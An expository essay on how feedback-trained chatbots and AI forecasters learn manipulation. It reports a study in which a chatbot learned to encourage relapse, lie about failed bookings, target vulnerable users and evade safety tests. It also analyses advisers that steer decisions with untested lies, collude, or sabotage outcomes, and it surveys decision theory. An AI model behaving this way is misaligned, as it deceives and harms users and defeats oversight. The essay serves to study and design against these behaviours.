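A chatbot rewarded for each "thumbs up" from a user is in the same position as the feed rewarded for actual clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such a chatbot learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users, whose messages and ratings came mostly from another copy of the same model. After each round of conversations,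 they trained it towards replies that users liked and away from those they disliked, until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in 28 settings, which they sorted into four groups.

In *therapy talk*, users want to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approve when the chatbot encourages them. In *booking assistance*, the chatbot's booking tool fails, but users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it. In *action advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which improves their later ratings. In *political questions*, users like to hear that they are right.

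Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. Before training, it had shown almost no problematic behaviour outside action advice, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

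Most people seeking help would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and everybody else approves only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns an approval rate of 98%, giving everyone encouragement earns 2%, and giving each group what it approves of earns 100%. However small the minority is, exploiting it doesn't reduce approval from the majority, as long as the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

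The descriptions made this easier by portraying the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also holds when the model is not told that these users are gullible. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the action-advice setting was unrealistic. The results are good evidence of how training on this kind of feedback affects a model, but not of how often real users give such feedback.

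Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which makes the behaviour harder to notice. Even without the added safety data, those tests often failed to flag the models, and a model that had learned to target only 2% of users scored no worse than before training.

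Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour from borderline cases it missed.

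Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning that a chatbot wrote before replying, after it was trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes misread the situation to do so. They caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Rewarding the chatbot according to the opinions users would have had without its influence would address some of these cases. In action advice, the chatbot gains by changing what users do, so basing the reward on the choice they would otherwise have made would remove the gain. In booking assistance, it gains from a false belief it created, and the designer could have its replies rated as a user who knew about the error would rate them. In therapy talk, the change would make no difference, because the user already wants encouragement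 when the conversation begins.

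## An adviser asked what each option would lead to

A forecast affects events through what people do after reading it. A decision-maker can therefore ask for conditional predictions, which are separate forecasts for each option, such as the chance of success if they choose A and the chance if they choose B. Each forecast already assumes a particular decision, so it can't come true by changing that decision, as the tennis forecasts could. If one option is to ignore the adviser, the forecast for that option is the one a counterfactual Oracle would give.

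The decision-maker then takes the option with the best forecast. The other forecasts become answers to counterfactual questions about the options not taken, and nobody finds out whether those answers were right.

### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 5% of the time. The adviser knows these probabilities and receives a squared-error penalty on its forecast for the option the decision-maker takes. For an honest forecast of q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for A and 0.0475 for B.

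If the adviser reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, the decision-maker chooses B. The adviser's expected penalty falls to 0.0475, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 5%. The adviser's record doesn't reveal the lie, because options that it gives a 5% chance do succeed 5% of the time.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Deaths are easier to predict without the extra care, so the adviser's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16. The adviser therefore does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the unit withholds the care.

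Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders take turns revising a public forecast for each option. A revision earns its score minus that of the forecast it replaced, and revisions for options that aren't chosen are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's forecasts are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second, and a trader believes the right probabilities are 70% and 80%.

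If the trader is honest, the manager hires the second developer, and the trader earns nothing because that developer's forecast was already right. If the trader pushes the second forecast below 70%, the manager hires the first developer, and the trader earns points for correcting the first forecast from 60% to 70%. The trader gains by steering the decision towards the option whose forecast needed the larger correction, whereas the adviser in the first example gains by steering it towards the more predictable option.

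### The impossibility result

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that a single adviser leads them to the option they would choose with the adviser's knowledge. Symmetric rules treat all options and all outcomes alike. The squared-error penalty is symmetric, since it doesn't depend on whether success is the outcome people want.

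The reason is easiest to see when there are two outcomes and the score depends only on the forecast for the chosen option. Let g(q) be an honest adviser's expected score when the chosen option succeeds with probability q. The rule is symmetric, so g(q) = g(1 − q), and strictly proper, so g is strictly convex, as in the rules for the counterfactual Oracle. Therefore g is lowest at q = 0.5, and every such rule gives the adviser a lower expected score for A than for any option with a different chance of success, including B.

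A designer can avoid this result by giving up symmetry. With g(q) = q², the honest adviser expects 0.25 points if the decision-maker takes A and 0.0025 if they take B, so it wants them to take A. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studies rules of this kind, which get a single expert to recommend the best option. It proves that such a rule exists exactly when a suitable convex function can represent the decision-maker's preferences, as it can for anyone who maximises an expected value. The simplest such rule pays the expert a share of the profit.

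However, the rule must then reflect how much each outcome is worth. Hudson objects that people often can't specify this, and that the method may fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker values or can report.

### Choosing at random

The other repair keeps the symmetric score and changes how the decision-maker chooses. After reading the forecasts, they take each option a with some probability d_a, which must be above zero for every option. They then divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option they took:

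score = s(p_a, o) / d_a.

Here p_a is the forecast for that option, o is the outcome, and s is any strictly proper scoring rule. The adviser's expected score is

Σ d_a · E[s(p_a, o)] / d_a = Σ E[s(p_a, o)],

where both sums run over all the options. The probabilities d_a cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the decision. It expects the same total as if somebody tested every option, and it can raise that total only by making each forecast more accurate. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are less likely to come up for marking, students neglect them, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when they do.

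Suppose the decision-maker takes the worse-looking option 1% of the time.

| How the decision-maker chooses and scores | Expected penalty, honest adviser | Expected penalty, adviser who reports A as 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking option | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Takes the other 1% of the time, undivided scores | 0.248 | 0.052 |
| Takes the other 1% of the time, divided scores | 0.2975 | 0.5376 |

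Randomness alone achieves little, because the decision-maker still takes B 99% of the time if the adviser lies. With division, the adviser loses 0.24 points on average by lying.

Armstrong's recipe produces the same incentives without division. An unbiasable coin makes 2% of the decisions, choosing A or B with equal probability, and the adviser is scored only on those decisions. The expected penalties are 0.002975 for honesty and 0.005376 for the lie, each a hundredth of the corresponding figure in the last row. No division is needed because the adviser can't influence which option the coin picks.

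A decision market can make traders strictly prefer to report their true beliefs only if every option has some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove this by imagining two traders who disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report earns both traders the same expected score, so the scoring rule can't make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief. There are a few exceptions when there is only one adviser, but Chen and colleagues doubt that these are useful in practice.

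### What the randomness costs

A 1% chance of taking B lowers the overall chance of success only from 50% to 49.55%. But if an option is to release a dangerous virus, nobody should take it even 1% of the time, and few people would go through with it if a random draw told them to. An adviser that expects them to back out knows that nobody will test its forecast for that option, so it can get rid of any option it dislikes by forecasting a catastrophe.

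Making the random choice rarer makes the scores noisier. With a 1% chance, an honest adviser's penalty averages 0.2975, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the decision-maker happens to take B and B succeeds, the penalty is 0.95² / 0.01 = 90.25, about 300 times the average. With a one-in-a-million chance, the average is still 0.2975, but the standard deviation is about 200.

This is a serious obstacle for a system that learns from its scores. When the chance is one in a million, an adviser that lies about A receives a penalty of about 0.05 on almost every decision, while an honest one receives about 0.25. Lying has the higher average penalty only because, once in a million decisions, it brings a penalty of about 490,000. A system trained on 100,000 decisions would probably never receive that large penalty, and would learn to lie.

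The organiser of a decision market also has to pay the traders. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's largest possible loss grows without bound as the chance of taking any option approaches zero, so the organiser's budget limits how reliably the organiser can take the best option. A human decision-maker may not know the probabilities with which they choose, and the scores have to be divided by those probabilities.

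### Two advisers competing for a fixed total

Hudson, who also designed the corrigibility transformation, found a way to take the best option every time with a symmetric rule. It needs at least two advisers. Each forecasts the result of every option, and the first adviser's score is

S₁ = s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the option taken. The second adviser's score is the same with the sign reversed, so the two always add up to zero. With more advisers, each one's score is its own minus the average of the others'.

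Suppose s is the negative squared error and q is the true chance of success. Each adviser's expected penalty is its squared error plus q(1 − q), so the first adviser's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Having a second adviser cancels the term for unpredictability, because an unpredictable option lowers both advisers' scores equally. Boeken and colleagues removed the same term from a forecaster's penalty, but they had to apply one forecast to several similar events.

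The decision-maker also needs a rule for when forecasts differ. For each option, they use the more favourable forecast, and then take the option that looks best.

| First adviser | Second adviser | Option taken | First adviser's expected score | Second adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Reports A as 0.01 | Honest | A | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reports A as 0.01 | Reports A as 0.01 | B | 0 | 0 |
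| Reports B as 0.6 | Honest | B | −0.30 | 0.30 |

If both advisers lie about A, the decision-maker takes B, but this is unstable because either adviser could gain 0.24 points by reporting A honestly, which would get A chosen and expose the other's error. Hudson proves that for any number of advisers who all know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson also proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would choose with full knowledge, and all the advisers forecast that option honestly.

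Using the more favourable forecast matters because, if the decision-maker used the less favourable one, an adviser could rule out A by forecasting a disaster, and the other adviser couldn't get A tested by contradicting it. Averaging the forecasts also works with two advisers if the decision-maker maximises expected utility, but with three or more, one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh the rest.

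Hudson also proves that these zero-sum rules are the only symmetric ones that can achieve this, and infers that training is unlikely to reward honest conditional predictions by accident.

### Forecasts for the options nobody takes

The advisers have no reason to lie about an option that the decision-maker won't take, but they also have little reason to be accurate about it. Competition limits the error for options that are nearly good enough. Suppose a third option, C, succeeds 45% of the time, and one adviser reports it as 30%. The other can report it as 51%, which gets C chosen over A. The second adviser's forecast is off by 6 points and the first's is off by 15, so the second adviser profits. To prevent this, each adviser must report C as at least 40%. B is so much worse that a rival couldn't profit by getting it chosen, so an adviser can still report it as zero.

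Sometimes the forecasts for rejected options matter in themselves. For example, developers might train an AI system to propose actions by rewarding each proposal according to its predicted results, but carry out only one. The decision-maker can again choose at random, but only among options they would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities, so unlike the earlier fix, this one never requires anybody to risk the virus. Hudson proves that the advisers then forecast all of those options honestly.

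The options must also be specific enough. If a diner asks only how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants, the adviser can still influence what they order. Listing every dish at every restaurant would leave less room for influence, but the list might be long. The diner can instead split the list in half, ask how much they would enjoy their meal if they chose from each half, and repeat with the better half until one dish is left. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 dishes, and the adviser has no reason to mislead at any stage.

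### A test with small networks

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually chose one of the options that looked best to it. Neural networks learned to predict the outcomes. Their training deliberately rewarded manipulation by taking into account how each forecast changed the decision.

A network trained alone became the most accurate about the options the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all the options rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained with the zero-sum score kept improving on all of these measures. In one version of this training, each network competed against an exact copy of itself, and in the other, random changes to a single network produced two slightly different forecasts.

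In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed more of this behaviour than ending the reward for it. Competition against an exact copy had almost the same effect as ending the reward, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. So where developers can keep a forecast's influence out of training, competition against an exact copy adds little. The scoring rule matters more for a system that works out for itself which forecast will score best, and these small networks don't do that.

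### Collusion and sabotage

Two advisers' scores always sum to zero, so agreeing to lie neither raises nor lowers their combined score. If both report A as 0.01, each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. AI advisers that had acquired some other goal in training might therefore cooperate to pursue it, a risk that Hudson acknowledges.

A commenter argued that training would soon end this, because either adviser could score higher by breaking the agreement, unless a system avoids ever trying the behaviour that would score better. Training can only reinforce a break that happens, and until one of the advisers reports A honestly, the decision-maker keeps taking B and nobody tests the forecasts for A.

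Another commenter asked whether competing advisers might try to make the world harder to predict. Hudson replied that this would hurt all of them equally and so cancel out, which follows from the formula for S₁. The commenter then pointed out that an adviser could still gain by making its own forecast come true. If everyone else expects a candidate to win the presidency, the adviser could forecast a defeat and bribe the candidate to drop out.

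The same thing can happen with option A. If one adviser reports A as 0 and the other as 0.5, the decision-maker takes A. The first adviser can then sabotage the project, which gives it a score of 0.5² − 0² = 0.25. The scoring rule removes the incentive to influence the decision, but not the incentive to influence what happens afterwards. Hudson agreed that an adviser able to act on the world would have such incentives, and relied on the fact that a predictive model can normally only make predictions.

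### Advisers who know different things

The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and the result can fail if one of them makes an honest mistake. Suppose the second adviser believes that B succeeds 60% of the time. The decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast and takes B. The first adviser, who knows that the true chance is 5%, can't prevent this and doesn't want to, because it earns 0.30 points from the other's error.

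A better-informed adviser can also exploit another adviser's mistake by lying. If B succeeds 45% of the time but the second adviser believes it is 10%, the first can report 51% to get B chosen over A, and gain about 0.12 points. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would keep advisers honest when they have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that choosing an option reveals something about the other advisers' forecasts, so each adviser has a reason to report what it would believe if it learned that option had been chosen.

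A commenter proposed dividing the work between two advisers instead. One recommends an option and is paid in proportion to how well it turns out, while the other forecasts the result of that option and earns an ordinary proper score. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things. Hudson objected that somebody must then judge how good the result was, a problem that symmetric rules avoid. The commenter answered that judging one actual result is easier than comparing long lists of possible results and their probabilities, as the decision-maker must do under the joint rule. Advisers who know that people will compare such lists also have a reason to look for options whose forecasts appeal to those people, whether or not the options are good.

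The simplest way to give two advisers the same knowledge is to use two copies of one model. The joint rule then works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, as the predictor on the Moon did. If a copy expects the other's forecast to always match its own, it will expect a score of zero whatever it reports, so the rule gives it no reason to be honest.

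## Newcomb's problem: using a coin to judge the agent's own actions

An adviser that competes with its own copy must treat the copy's forecast either as fixed or as tied to its own. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the same question about a prediction. An agent may take both a transparent box and an opaque box, or the opaque box alone. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

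| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected value of the outcome, given that the agent takes that action. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

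Under causal decision theory, an outcome's probability must depend on the act causally and not merely as evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is there, so the theory recommends taking both.

### Letting a coin choose

Armstrong's recipe can also be applied to the agent's own choice. With probability 0.99, X=1 and the agent does what it has decided. With probability 0.01, X=0 and a fair coin picks the action. The predictor can't foresee X or the coin flip, so it fills the box according to what the agent will decide. The agent values each action only by what follows when X=0.

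Let m be the probability that the opaque box is full. The coin has no connection with the contents, so

E[money | X=0, one box] = 1,000,000m

E[money | X=0, both boxes] = 1,000,000m + 1,000.

Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better for every value of m, so the agent decides to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. In 995 games out of 1,000, the agent leaves with $1,000. In the other five, the coin makes it take only the empty box, so the agent averages $995. An agent that had decided on one box would average 0.995 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,005.

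If the predictor also foresees the coin, the box is full when the coin picks one box and empty when it picks both. In the cases with X=0, taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent decides on one box. If the predictor foresees the coin only with probability r, and otherwise bases its prediction on the agent's decision, taking one box looks better by 1,000,000r − 1,000 dollars, which is positive for any r above 0.001.

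The agent can't influence the coin in any of these versions, so X is always unbiasable. But the verdict depends on whether the predictor can foresee X, which the definition of an unbiasable event doesn't mention.

### The exchange under Armstrong's post

Soares objected that an agent following Armstrong's recipe, which plans for X=0, will take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, if the predictor is right when X=1 but not necessarily when X=0. He had discussed something similar with a colleague at a workshop, and he also wrote the essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*.

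Armstrong intended the idea only for events outside the agent's decision, but Christiano said he had used it in an earlier post to implement causal decision theory.

The random draw in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* selects some of a system's actions for scoring but doesn't replace them. Suppose such a draw selects one game of Newcomb's problem in 100. If the predictor foresees the agent's choices, the scored games pay $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and a learner that compares these payoffs will come to prefer one box. Replacing the agent's choice with a coin toss, by contrast, breaks the link between the choice and the prediction.

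### A copy in the prisoner's dilemma

Soares's other example was an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. To decide, the agent has to imagine defecting. Soares asked whether it should then imagine that its copy defects too, or hold the copy's action constant.

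If each agent has its own coin, an agent's coin can change its own action but not its copy's. Let c be the probability that the copy cooperates. When the agent's coin picks the action, cooperating gets 2c points on average and defecting gets 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c. Defecting is 1 point better for every c, so both agents decide to defect. When neither coin intervenes, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

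Soares and Fallenstein formalise causal decision theory in a way that gives the same result. They represent the situation as a causal graph with a single node for the agent's action. The agent evaluates an option by setting that node, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The copy's action has a separate node, which the intervention doesn't change.

But if one coin sets both agents' actions, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, so both decide to cooperate. The agents could share a coin by accident, for example if two copies of a program generate their "random" numbers from the same starting value. The recipe doesn't answer Soares's question, because the answer depends on how the coins are connected.

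Near-copies of the agent are even harder to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses the idea that an agent fully controls the action of an exact copy, and that this control drops sharply as the other agent becomes less similar. It leaves open how to make this precise.

### How rare the random event can be

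Random trials harm the agent whenever the coin picks a bad action, so a designer will want them to be rare. But making X=0 very rare leads to the strange beliefs that Christiano warned about, such as the sceptical hypothesis that the agent's world is fake.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has built a fake world around it in which the random device always gives X=0. If the true device gives X=0 with probability ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the fake world, once the agent assumes that X=0, as about

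10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + ε).

| Chance of X=0 in the ordinary world | Probability of the fake world, given X=0 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 0.999 |

In the last row, an agent that plans for X=0 plans almost entirely for the fake world, so it chooses its boxes by guessing what that world's builder would reward. The chance of X=0 must therefore stay well above the combined probability of all such fake-world hypotheses, and a designer may not know what probability a capable system assigns to them.

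Christiano thought that making the agent so confident in an ordinary model of the world that it never takes these hypotheses seriously could also go wrong quickly. For example, an agent that gives tampering a probability of zero can never learn from evidence of tampering.

By 2018 Christiano was arguing for evidential decision theory, which has its own trouble with rare events. *EDT vs CDT 2* (Christiano, 2018) discusses an argument for causal decision theory that he considered important, which is that evidential decision theory can require conditioning on the impossible. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes gives "I take one box" a probability of zero, so it can't calculate what to expect if it takes one box. A random trial would give that action a positive probability.

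### Agents that know what they will do

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty using an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If the agent knows that it will take the $5 bill, calculating the expected value of taking the $10 bill requires dividing by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof still has the problem. Suppose an agent takes the $10 bill by default, but takes the $5 bill if it finds a proof that doing so pays more. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 bill I get $5, and if I take the $10 bill I get nothing".

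If P had a proof, the agent would eventually find it and take the $5 bill. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that any statement for which one can prove this is provable. So P has a proof, and given enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5 bill. The agent never discovers that its belief about the $10 bill is absurd, because it never takes that bill.

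A little uncertainty about its own actions doesn't necessarily help the agent. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that it would have to be insane to go right, concludes that doing so would be a disaster, and keeps going left. The cosmic ray has bad consequences of its own, as did the storm that cut the line to the factory inspectors.

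The survey then discusses epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to take each action with some small probability. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it could treat its random actions as a special case and ignore what it learned from them. One suggested rule is that the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. It can then learn from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10, if it plays similar games often enough.

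### Random acts and deliberate ones

Such trials show what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing predictably. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program, and wants to hire somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it.

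Suppose the job pays $3,000 and a theft adds $500. An agent that is normally honest gets the job. If a random trial then makes it steal, it earns $3,500, because the interviewer couldn't foresee the theft or doesn't think a single lapse deserves punishment. The agent learns that stealing earns more and adopts it as its normal behaviour. At its next interview, it doesn't get the job because it now normally steals, so it earns nothing. A random trial of honesty also earns nothing, because the interviewer has already turned the agent away, so further trials don't reveal the mistake.

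This is Newcomb's problem with the job in place of the million. A similar gap can appear even when nobody reads any programs. A shop that halves its prices on a few random days may sell far more on those days because customers stock up, but they would have no reason to stock up if it halved its prices permanently.

The designer could flip the coin earlier and use the result to rewrite the agent's program before the interview. The interviewer would then also reject an agent randomly assigned to steal, and the agent would learn that a habit of stealing leads to rejection. This is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor foresees the result of the coin flip. The method works only if the interviewer treats a program chosen at random for one trial the same as a permanent one.

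### Others who can recognise a trial

Anyone who can tell a trial from a real decision can use the trials to mislead the agent. Suppose an agent buys parts from a supplier and normally pays $10 too much per order. On one order in 100, a coin makes it refuse to pay the extra. The supplier can inspect the agent's reasoning and sees that it was about to pay, so it knows the refusal is only a trial. It responds by destroying $200 worth of its own stock, causing delays that cost the agent $50.

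The agent learns that refusing costs it $50 and paying costs it $10, so it keeps paying. Over 100 orders, the supplier collects 99 × 10 = $990 in overpayments and loses $200 on the trial, so it ends up $790 ahead. The agent never learns from its trials that if it decided to refuse for good, the supplier would sell at the normal price, because destroying stock would then only lose the supplier money.

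An agent that only imagines refusing is even easier to fool. It intervenes on a model of the world, setting its action to "refuse" but leaving its earlier reasoning unchanged. If the supplier in the model inspects that reasoning, it finds an agent that was about to pay and can infer that the situation is hypothetical. The real supplier can then adopt a policy of ruining itself whenever it finds such a mismatch between reasoning and action. It never has to do so, because the mismatch occurs only in the agent's imagination.

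Assuming that nobody can look inside the agent hides the problem but doesn't solve it. A supplier with a copy of the agent's program could run it, find that it recommends paying, and notice the mismatch. To prevent this, the agent would also have to imagine a different result for the supplier's calculation, but setting the agent's own action in the model doesn't change that result.

### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

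Defenders of two-boxing accept that one-boxers usually leave richer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz attributes this to the predictor, which offers evidential agents a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and causal agents a choice between nothing and $1,000. On this view, causal agents choose the better of their two options by taking both boxes, while evidential agents give up an extra $1,000 by taking only one.

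*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) rejects this defence. It proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. A predictor that works out what the agent will do has calculated the same function, so a different output would mean a different prediction. Schwarz's critique, *On Functional Decision Theory*, summarises the standard behind this argument as the view that whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent. By that standard, the two-boxer can't blame the predictor for the empty box, because the agent's own pattern of behaviour led the predictor to leave it empty.

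A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows how much this difference in standards can matter even when the agent doesn't control the uncertain event. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is scored with a proper scoring rule, then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice has a low card, showing it reduces her loss from 25 cents to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that she has a high card whenever she doesn't show one, and she then loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents under this policy, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. The draw is an outside event of the kind Armstrong had in mind, but what would have happened with a high card still depends on Alice's policy for low ones.

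*Embedded Agency* describes an alternative called updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to. An agent that follows it keeps its low card hidden and also does well in problems like Newcomb's. However, its earlier self must foresee every situation that might arise, which a realistic agent can't do.

The functional theory also has a gap, because an agent evaluating an action it won't take must suppose that a fixed function returns something other than what it does return. This is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13 and then having to decide which other sums would change. *Embedded Agency* lists this among the open problems of decision theory. A coin toss involves no such contradiction, so random trials remain attractive despite their faults.

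A designer can settle part of the dispute without choosing between the theories. The designer writes the agent's program before the predictor studies it, so the program helps cause the prediction. Even by the standards of causal decision theory, then, building the agent that averages $1,000,005 is better than building the one that averages $995.

The causal agent's blind spot can also be useful. It keeps Fallenstein's predictor on the Moon and two competing copies of an adviser honest.
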